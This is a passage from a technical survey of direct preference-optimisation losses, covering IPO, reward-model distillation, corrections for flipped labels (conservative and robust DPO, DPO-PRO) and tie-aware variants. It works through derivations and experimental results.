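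Fisch and colleagues prove that under IPO, adding a label that prefers one answer to another can shrink the difference between their implicit rewards. If B beats A and C beats B, once each, with a target difference of ½ per label, IPO puts C's implicit reward 1 above A's. If C then also beats A directly, the new label's target is also ½, and the least-squares fit reduces the difference to 0.67.

DPO and IPO share some problems. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves that neither can improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without also moving it away from the reference on prompts where the reference is already ideal. Suppose 80% of people prefer an answer and the reference policy already gives it 80% of the time. At β = 1, DPO's best policy raises this to 94% and IPO's to 84%. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal, since two-stage RLHF is also designed to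 favour popular answers more than the reference does. IPO also doesn't help when the policy class is limited. On the skewed dataset from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, it makes the best answer the rarest, as DPO does.

### Experiments with three and four answers

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on tiny problems without prompts or language models. In one, the data contained three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained a policy with one adjustable score per answer for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. The DPO policy always chose A by the end of training at every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the reference when β was larger. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the IPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

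They also report that DPO removes an answer that never wins, whatever the value of β, while IPO lowers its probability gradually as β falls. This case matters because in a small dataset many answers appear only once and half of those lose. However, the dataset printed in the paper contains two comparisons, in which A and B each beat the other once, so neither loss would depend on C's score. The reported result makes sense only if C lost at least one comparison, perhaps to B.

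The last example has four answers with known preferences, some of them cyclic. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO favoured the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to the 99% preference.

That explanation can't be complete. The fourth answer has an average win rate of 69% and the first only 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result on the Borda count implies that DPO's implicit reward should also rank the fourth answer first if all pairs are equally common. Unequal sampling or unfinished training could explain the difference. With equally common pairs and enough labels, the implicit rewards from IPO and DPO rank the answers in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps.

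### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues keep IPO's squared error but replace its uniform target. They train an explicit reward model on the preference data, score both answers in every pair, and then train the policy until its margin matches the difference in scores. The loss is

L_distill = E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m(y₁, y₂))²],

where m(y₁, y₂) is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. If the reward model always scored the chosen answer ½ above the rejected one, this would be the IPO loss multiplied by β². With a real reward model, an obvious improvement can have a large target and a slight one a small target.

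The best policy under the distillation loss is provably also the best under the RLHF objective for the same reward, provided that the pairs cover all possible answers. The reward model doesn't have to be a Bradley–Terry model and can be larger than the policy, and the pairs don't need preference labels. Developers can compute all the scores in advance, and the policy still generates no text during training. Distillation restores the separate reward-modelling stage that DPO removed, so developers can again regularise or underfit the reward.

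A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses several. For each candidate policy, they take the reward model under which it improves least on the reference policy, and they choose the policy for which this smallest improvement is largest. They prove that, among the policies that are optimal for some reward model in the set, the solution is the one that minimises KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence reverses the arguments of the usual penalty, and it becomes large when the policy gives low probability to answers that are common under the reference. In training, they fit the policy on each batch to whichever reward model it already matches best, and add this divergence as a penalty. A set with too few reward models may not include a good one, while a set with too many will keep the policy at the reference.

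To test this, they relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model and treated its labels as the true preferences. The longer summary won in 61% of the pairs where lengths clearly differed. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, so that some sets misrepresented how length relates to the true preferences. The pessimistic version used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias.

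When longer summaries were preferred at most half the time, every method that used distillation achieved a higher true reward than DPO and IPO, and the five-model version generally did best. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, plain distillation from one reward model did best. DPO with the penalty but without distillation did no better than the distilled methods, so the reward model seems to matter more than the penalty.

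The researchers behind the five-model version knew that length was the problem and varied it on purpose, but developers usually lack that knowledge. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the five-model version won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, while plain distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. The experiments support distillation as a defence against skewed data, but they don't isolate the effect of infinite margins.

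Barla and colleagues apply pessimism without an explicit reward model. They train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data, then combine them so that an answer is likely only if every policy gives it a reasonable probability. Their proof covers finite sets of prompts and answers. In their experiments, the method improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well at 34 billion. However, generating text requires running all the policies.

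### IPO and DPO on language models

The original IPO paper left language models to future research. Later comparisons mostly show little difference between the IPO and DPO losses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each method separately, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. Separate tuning matters because the same β has a different meaning in each loss, as the earlier table showed. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, IPO won 91.4% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries and DPO won 91.2%. With Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, IPO had the highest length-corrected win rate of the eight methods tested.

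Liu and colleagues compared the two on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The table gives average scores.

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 25.4 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 38.2 |

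Two other experiments favour DPO over IPO. *POPri* (2025), which uses preference training to generate synthetic data for private datasets, reports that DPO overfitted, but that IPO didn't fix the overfitting and gave worse results. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and compared both losses with a new method, MADPO, which uses a reward model to strengthen the signal from subtle pairs and weaken it for obvious ones. MADPO won more often than it lost, by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 65 to 68 points against IPO.

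Rho attributes IPO's weakness to its rigid target, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found no such weakness on the same kind of data. Rho tried only three values of β, from 0.01 to 0.1, and trained small adapters instead of the whole network, so the settings may have been poorly suited to IPO.

Rho's other results suggest that overconfidence on obvious pairs wasn't the main problem. DPO's wins over the untrained model exceeded its losses by 42 to 45 points. Weakening the signal from obvious pairs raised this lead to 48 to 52 points, while strengthening the signal from subtle pairs raised it to 80 to 83. MADPO also doesn't stop the loss from pushing the margin towards infinity, because it only multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a positive weight, and the weighted loss on a single label still falls as the margin grows.

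## Correcting for a known rate of wrong labels

IPO keeps margins finite but still treats every label as correct. A developer who knows what share of the labels are flipped can adjust the loss to account for them. Conservative DPO and robust DPO both assume this share is known, but they change the DPO loss in opposite directions.

### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20–40% of labels are wrong. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites seven works for this figure. One is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collects noise rates in a table. The other six are the sources of that table.

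Gao and colleagues define a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's preference, but the table mostly records how often two judges disagreed. The 19–37% for human annotators comes from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations on which two people agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. The 21–37% for reward models is the share of human labels that the models failed to predict. Human labels therefore count as noisy in one row and as the truth in another.

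The rate at which two annotators disagree overstates how often each is wrong, even when every pair has a right answer. Two annotators who each independently mislabel 10.6% of pairs disagree on 19% of them.

The definition also counts ordinary differences of opinion as noise. In one simulation, Gao and colleagues drew labels from a Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature, which at 1 is exactly the model that DPO assumes. They reached 30% noise on Anthropic's helpfulness data at a temperature of 1.06, and 20% on Reddit summaries at 0.9. Labels that fit DPO's assumptions perfectly would therefore count as 20–30% noisy.

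Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several human judgements per pair. They found clear disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When they sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, the most common cause was how long or detailed an answer should be. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likewise attributes fewer than a quarter of such disagreements to pure annotation error. These estimates exclude mistakes that all the annotators of a pair share.

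Newer estimates vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 39% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 48% in SHP. The SHP figure can't be a rate of random errors, because random errors at that rate would prevent any model from matching more than 52% of the labels, and a reward model in Gao and colleagues' table matched 74%.

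### Labels flipped at random

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the simplest model of error. People form preferences according to Bradley–Terry, and then each record swaps the two answers with probability ε, which is below one half and the same for every pair. If a share p of people prefer an answer, the share of recorded labels in its favour is

q = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p.

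With ε = 0.1, a true preference of 90% becomes 82% in the labels, so plain DPO fits a margin of 1.52 instead of 2.20, as in the earlier example of careless labelling.

Random flips don't change which answer has the majority, because q is above 50% exactly when p is. They shrink the margins, multiplying them by about 1 − 2ε for weak preferences and by a smaller factor for strong ones, since no recorded preference can exceed 1 − ε. This affects the policy much as setting β too high would.

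This may explain a result from Gao and colleagues, who used DPO to train a model of 770 million parameters on labels from a much larger reward model, after adding noise to the labels. Raising β to protect the model from the noise didn't help, and sometimes made things worse. They also found that ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Liang and colleagues quote only the larger drop. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time.

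### Two corrections with opposite signs

Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss for a recorded label, so that ℓ(−m) is the loss for the opposite label. The most direct correction is to maximise the probability of the recorded labels, flips included, which gives the loss

−log[(1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m)].

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for annotators who answer at random 10% of the time is this formula with ε = 0.05.

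The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the brackets therefore gives an upper bound on this loss:

L_conservative = (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m).

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this loss in a 2023 note as conservative DPO (cDPO). It is a form of label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of as certain.

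Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reverse loss instead of adding it, and rescale the result. They call this robust DPO (rDPO):

L_robust = [(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The robust loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips is the DPO loss on the correct label. To prove this, let m be the margin in favour of the answer that the annotator really chose. With probability 1 − ε the record is right and the loss is the formula above. With probability ε the record is flipped, and the loss is the same formula with m and −m exchanged. The average is

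{[(1 − ε)² − ε²]·ℓ(m) + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]·ℓ(−m)} / (1 − 2ε).

The second bracket is zero. The first equals 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves ℓ(m).

The difference between the two corrections is easier to see after a small rearrangement. Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the losses become

L_conservative = ℓ(m) + ε·m,

L_robust = ℓ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]·m.

With ε = 0.1, conservative DPO adds 0.1m to the plain DPO loss, where m is the margin, and robust DPO subtracts 0.125m. Conservative DPO therefore lowers each pair's gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − 0.1, while robust DPO raises it to σ(−m) + 0.125. As a result, a flipped label does more damage under robust DPO than under plain DPO, and the method relies on the correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones.

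The proof doesn't use the logistic form of ℓ, so the same correction works for explicit reward models and for other pairwise losses. For IPO, the correction raises the target margin from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε), or 0.625 at ε = 0.1. At that error rate, ordinary IPO with β reduced by 20% would give the same result.

### Many labels per pair, or only one

The table compares the best-fitting margins at ε = 0.1. In the middle column, the pair has many labels and a true preference of 90%, so the correct margin is 2.20. In the last column, the pair has a single label.

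| Loss | Many labels | One label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.52 | infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | infinite |
| Likelihood with flips | 2.20 | infinite |

With many labels, conservative DPO makes the shrinkage worse. Smoothing has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels, so a preference that the flips had already reduced from 90% to 82% falls to 75.6%. Robust DPO recovers the original 90%, since (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. The loss based on the likelihood with flips also has its minimum at the right margin, although Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased because its average value differs from the DPO loss on correct labels.

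With one label and ε = 0.1, conservative DPO stops increasing the margin when σ(−m) = ε, at m = log 9 ≈ 2.20. Plain and robust DPO both favour an infinite margin. Plain DPO's weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, but robust DPO's never drops below 0.125. The robust DPO loss therefore has no lower limit, reaching −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at a margin of 100. Unlikelihood training has the same kind of constant push.

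Collecting a moderate number of labels per pair doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each pair has ten labels, the true preference for the better answer is 90%, and ε = 0.1. At least nine of the recorded labels will favour the better answer 44% of the time, and in those cases robust DPO has no finite best margin. Plain DPO has no finite best margin only when all ten labels agree, which happens 14% of the time.

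Conservative and robust DPO therefore solve different problems. Conservative DPO limits how much the policy can learn from a single label, and would be useful even if every label were correct. Robust DPO corrects for the average effect of flipped labels, which requires pooling many labels. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the network has to do the pooling by treating similar pairs alike. Robust DPO therefore suits short training runs in which the network learns general patterns, but becomes dangerous once the network starts to memorise individual pairs.

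Conservative DPO's limit is also looser than it looks. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 3.5 billion, while IPO's target of ½ multiplies them by 148. Conservative DPO would need ε = 0.38 to match IPO's target.

### The error bound and the first experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the weights learned by robust DPO is at most of the order of

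[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n),

where d is the number of adjustable weights and n the number of labels. Flips therefore multiply the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The factor is 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 6 at ε = 0.3 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

The proof requires a known ε, a reference policy that gives varied enough answers, and a log-linear policy, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. The proof also limits the size of the weights, and therefore of the margins, which rules out the runaway margins described above.

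Their main experiment resembled Rafailov and colleagues' film-review test, again with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They used GPT-2 Large, kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and then flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average reward after training, where 1 is the maximum.

| Training labels and loss | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
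| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the same flipped labels, IPO reached 0.82 and SLiC 0.90. The experiment suited robust DPO well because training went through the 10,000 pairs less than twice, and one simple rule, that positive reviews are preferred, explained all the correct labels, so the network could combine evidence across pairs.

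How far each loss moves the policy towards positive text may explain much of the result. When everyone prefers the positive review, flipping 40% of the labels leaves a recorded preference of 60%, and plain DPO fits a margin of 0.41. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.4 fits a margin of only 0.08, so it learns almost no preference. Robust DPO's margin has no upper limit, and on this task moving further towards positive text is always right. A smaller β might therefore have closed much of the gap for plain DPO.

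The second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without added label flips. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for robust DPO, from 0.1 to 0.4, and the lowest worked best. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51% over the SFT model's, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The three methods ranked the same with GPT-2 Large, at 24%, 22% and 18%. These are early results on small models, and a later section covers a 2026 comparison of noise-robust losses.

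### When the assumed rate is wrong

Nobody knows the true ε of a real dataset. The table shows the effect of assuming values from 0 to 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1, the true preference is 90% and the pair has many labels.

| Assumed ε | Margin, robust DPO | Margin, conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.78 | 1.31 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| 0.15 | 3.11 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | infinite | 0.81 |

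Guessing ε too low under robust DPO removes only part of the shrinkage. Guessing too high is worse, because the correction exaggerates the preference and, from ε = 0.18 upwards, implies a target probability of 100% or more. Conservative DPO never produces such a target, and a high guess only weakens the learned preference.

The most harmful mistake would be to use a disagreement rate as ε. Suppose a dataset contains no errors, but a developer reads that 20–40% of labels are noisy and sets ε to 0.2. Robust DPO then pushes the margin towards infinity for every pair on which at least 80% of annotators prefer the same response, because it treats the minority's real preferences as wrong labels.

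Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing ε by validation. Some held-out labels are flipped too, but random flips don't change which of two models predicts more of the true preferences, so accuracy on noisy labels is still a fair way to compare models. But accuracy depends only on the order of the two answers in each pair, and ε mainly affects the size of the margin. The value of 0.1 that worked best on Anthropic's data is therefore a useful setting, not an estimate of how many of its labels are wrong.

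### When some pairs attract more errors

Wrong labels aren't spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, and that most corrections assume a uniform error rate.

When the rate of flipped labels varies between prompts, correcting with the right average rate can still give the wrong margins. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with no flipped labels, and half are hard, with 20% flipped, so the average is 10%. Suppose also that the true preference is 90% on every prompt, which is a margin of 2.20. On the easy prompts, the recorded preference is also 90%, and robust DPO with ε = 0.1 raises it to 100%, an infinite margin. On the hard prompts, the recorded preference is 74%, which robust DPO corrects to only 80%, a margin of 1.39. Plain DPO would fit the correct margin of 2.20 on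 the easy prompts and 1.05 on the hard ones.

If annotators share a misconception and get most labels for some prompt wrong, robust DPO pushes the policy further in the wrong direction than plain DPO does, because it assumes that the true majority is larger than the recorded one.

Besides uniform flips, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, consider a noise model in which annotators choose the better answer with probability σ(α·Δr). Here Δr is the true reward difference and α measures how reliable the annotators are, so errors are common on close pairs and rare on clear ones. These labels still follow a Bradley–Terry model, with every reward multiplied by α. Given enough labels, plain DPO learns the rescaled rewards, and a developer can undo the scaling by multiplying β by α. Correcting with a constant ε would be wrong, because it adds most to the clearest preferences, where this model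 has the fewest errors.

Zhu and colleagues also calculate that when the flip rate varies between pairs, each pair shifts the average gradient by its own flip rate times the difference between the gradients for the reversed label and the correct one. An exact correction would need every pair's flip rate, which can't be determined from one label per pair.

### Guarding against a worst-case preference

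Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid assuming a flip rate. They start from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer the first answer in a pair, and train the policy for the least favourable share p close to q. They call the method DPO-PRO, short for DPO with preference robustness. "Close" means that

(p − q)² ≤ ρ·q·(1 − q),

where the developer chooses ρ. The worst p is the one that most contradicts the policy, so it lies √(ρ·q·(1 − q)) above or below q, or at 0 or 1 if that would go out of range. If m is the first answer's margin over the second, and p stays within range, the loss becomes

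q·ℓ(m) + (1 − q)·ℓ(−m) + √(ρ·q·(1 − q))·|m|.

The last term penalises a margin in either direction, most heavily when opinion is evenly split. The table gives the best margin for several estimates.

| Estimated preference q | Without protection | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 82% | 1.52 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO ignores every preference between 35% and 65%. It doesn't undo flips. When flipped labels turn a true 90% preference into 82%, its margin is even further from the correct 2.20 than conservative DPO's. It also gives no protection on most datasets, because they have a single label per pair, which makes q = 100% and reduces the loss to exactly plain DPO.

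When each pair has a single label, Kim and colleagues suggest first smoothing q to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the best margin is 1.42, the same as for conservative DPO with ε = 0.195. DPO-PRO adds something new only when the estimates differ between pairs, as they can when several annotators vote, a language model judges each pair repeatedly or a reward model supplies probabilities.

The researchers tested this last case by training Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with preference probabilities from a reward model. They added noise by mixing each probability with its reverse. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by the reward model. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that guards against shifts in the whole dataset.

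| Method | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level, but at 30% both other methods beat it. It led at 60% because learning nothing is better than learning from labels that are mostly wrong. When 60% of the labels are reversed, every estimated preference lies between 40% and 60%, and most point the wrong way. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 ignores all preferences in that range, so its best policy is the untrained reference.

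With GPT-4o mini as the judge, DPO-PRO did worse than both methods with no noise and with 30% noise, and beat them only with 60% noise. In another test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons and DPO won 55%. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 64% and DPO won 45%. Noisier labels shouldn't improve a method this much, so the results probably vary a lot from run to run.

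## Ties and degrees of preference

Many pairs have no better answer, but corrections for flipped labels assume that every pair has one and that some labels are wrong about which it is. If people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the log-odds are zero, so the correct margin is also zero. Reversing the label wouldn't help, because training would then push the two answers apart just as hard in the other direction. Robust DPO increases this push, whichever answer is labelled as preferred.

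Ties are common. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted them in three datasets. GPT-4 gave both answers the same quality score in 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback and 12.1% of pairs in a widely used subset. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, people declared a tie 29.4% of the time. One UltraFeedback prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers describe her as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5, but the dataset records the one that adds "Confidence: 95%" as the winner.

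### A tie recorded as a win

Plain DPO treats a label that picks one of two equally good answers as a real preference and trains the model to favour the chosen one. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward margin of 2 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 485 million.

The damage is smaller if similar ties have labels in both directions and the network treats them alike. The average push on the margin m is then

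½·σ(−m) − ½·σ(m) = −½·tanh(m/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The push is zero at m = 0 and pulls any other margin back towards zero. A developer can get the same average without relying on chance by entering each tied pair twice, once in each order.

Most developers discard ties instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar answers and the Qwen2 team kept only the best and worst of several samples. Discarding a tie avoids the false push but also removes the pull towards zero, so the policy's margin between two equally good answers depends entirely on what it has learned from clear pairs.

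### What tied pairs teach

Training on clear preferences can make a model reward length or flattery if the better answers also tend to be longer or more flattering. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call a feature spurious if it correlates with preferences in the training data without making an answer better. They add tied pairs that differ only in spurious features, give them random labels and leave the DPO loss unchanged. The random labels push the reward margin between tied answers towards zero, which the model can only reach by no longer rewarding the spurious features. The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* explains that a tie is a stronger constraint than a win because it requires two rewards to be equal, while a win only requires one to be higher.

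They tested this by having a small Llama model choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in training, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. The table gives the model's accuracy when the test data kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
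| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Their theory also holds that DPO "generically" rewards spurious features even with unlimited labels. An exception is when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality. DPO then recovers the true reward with unlimited labels, so the spurious features get a weight of exactly zero. But when labels are limited and the spurious features have a correlation of 0.99 with quality, ties can separate the two, which clear pairs can barely do.

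Some ties are more useful for training than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that a tie with a margin of zero provides no training signal, since tanh(0) = 0. They recommend training on the ties to which an existing DPO model gives the largest margins, in either direction, and report that a small selection works about as well as a larger random one. The method relies on the pairs really being tied. If one answer is better, a large margin may be correct, and the method will favour such pairs.

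*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) deliberately reverses labels. When two answers are equal in factual accuracy, it always marks the one with the less favoured style as the winner. It weights these pairs to cancel the style bias of the clear pairs at the start of training. This works only for a bias that the developer can identify and measure. Random labels also act on unnoticed biases, provided that some tied pairs differ in them.

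### The probability of a tie

Labelling a tied pair at random, or once in each direction, fits the tie into a model with only two outcomes. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties as a third outcome long before language models, and Chen and colleagues use two of these extensions.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds a threshold of perception. A Bradley–Terry judge picks the first answer if the reward difference d plus logistic noise is above zero. In the Rao–Kupper model, the total must exceed a threshold α, and the judge declares a tie if it lies between −α and α. The probabilities are

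P(win) = σ(d − α),

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α).

Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the ratio of wins to losses at e^d, as in Bradley–Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2)),

P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−d/2) · P(win).

The tie parameter, α in Rao–Kupper and ν in Davidson, sets how often equally good answers tie. The probability is (e^α − 1)/(e^α + 1) for Rao–Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) for Davidson, and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when the parameter is zero. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good answers tie half the time, which gives α = log 3, or about 1.10, and ν = 1. The table shows the probabilities at these settings.

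| Model | Win, tie, loss at d = 0 | Win, tie, loss at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 50%, 0%, 50% | 88%, 0%, 12% |
| Rao–Kupper | 25%, 50%, 25% | 71%, 25%, 4% |
| Davidson | 25%, 50%, 25% | 53%, 39%, 7% |

With ν = 1, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley–Terry judges who each perceive half the reward difference, if a split vote counts as a tie.

The choice of model also determines whether discarding ties distorts the estimated difference between two answers. Suppose the true difference is 2 and many people compare the answers. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes favour the better answer by 7.4 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives the correct difference. Under Rao–Kupper, they favour it by 16.5 to 1, and the fit gives 2.80. If people declare ties because they can't perceive small differences, dropping those ties makes the learned preferences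 too strong.

### The losses and their pull on a tied pair

DPO can use either model because the implicit reward comes from the KL-penalised objective and doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry. Both models use only the reward difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels as before. Replacing d with the margin m and taking the negative logarithm gives a loss for each kind of record.

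| Loss | Clear preference | Tie, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK | −log σ(m − α) | −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α) |
| DPO-D | log(1 + e^(−m) + 2ν·e^(−m/2)) | log(1 + e^(−m) + 2ν·e^(−m/2)) + m/2 |

The DPO-RK loss for a tie is the sum of its losses for a win in each order of the pair. The table compares the push on a tied pair's margin under four treatments. A positive number means the push increases the margin.

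| Margin m | Plain DPO, recorded as a win | Plain DPO, average of both orders | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 5 | +0.01 | −0.49 | −0.98 | −0.42 |

Only the first treatment pushes tied answers apart. The others pull the margin between them toward zero, DPO-RK most strongly and DPO-D less strongly than plain DPO trained on both orders of the pair. A developer therefore doesn't need a new loss just to bring tied margins to zero.

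The new losses also change how training treats clear preferences. DPO-RK becomes plain DPO with a constant α subtracted from the margin, which raises the starting weight from 0.50 to 0.75. DPO-D starts at 0.50, but its weight falls more slowly, to 0.27 at a margin of 2 compared with plain DPO's 0.12. Under either loss, a pair with a single one-sided label has no finite best margin.

### Translation and summarisation

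Chen and colleagues tested the losses on translation from Chinese and French into English, using a 7-billion-parameter model. For each Chinese sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Chen and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they treated the pair with the smallest margin under an existing DPO model as tied, so 15% of the pairs were ties.

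When plain DPO was also trained on ties, with the higher-scoring answer treated as the winner, its translations and summaries got worse at nearly every level of KL divergence from the reference. Adding the same ties did not cause this harm with DPO-RK and DPO-D. Both losses did about as well as plain DPO trained only on clear pairs, but at a smaller KL divergence. Raising β would also have kept the policy closer to the reference, so the useful comparison is at equal divergence, where DPO-RK and DPO-D did better.

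Even plain DPO stayed closer to the reference model when its data included ties. The effect was strongest in translation, where half of the pairs were ties. When people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two, whatever the value of β.

The table gives results for new Chinese translations at β = 0.1. The margins are averages with standard deviations, and the last two columns give the share of pairs correctly classified as clear or tied using the trained policy's margins. The classification uses Davidson's model for DPO-D and the Rao–Kupper model for the other rows.

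| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87% | 33% |
| DPO, ties as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72% | 62% |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 75% | 72% |
| DPO-D, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 80% | 68% |

The first row shows the effect of discarding ties. The average margin on tied pairs is near zero, but individual margins are typically large in either direction, so the policy is far more likely to produce one response than the other even though neither is better. At β = 0.1, a margin of 13 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by about 10^56.

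No annotator declared these ties, which come from an automatic measure or a DPO model. The summarisation ties are especially doubtful. Chen and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the smallest margins improved plain DPO's summaries, whereas Qi and colleagues recommend keeping such pairs, so a small implicit margin is weak evidence of a tie.

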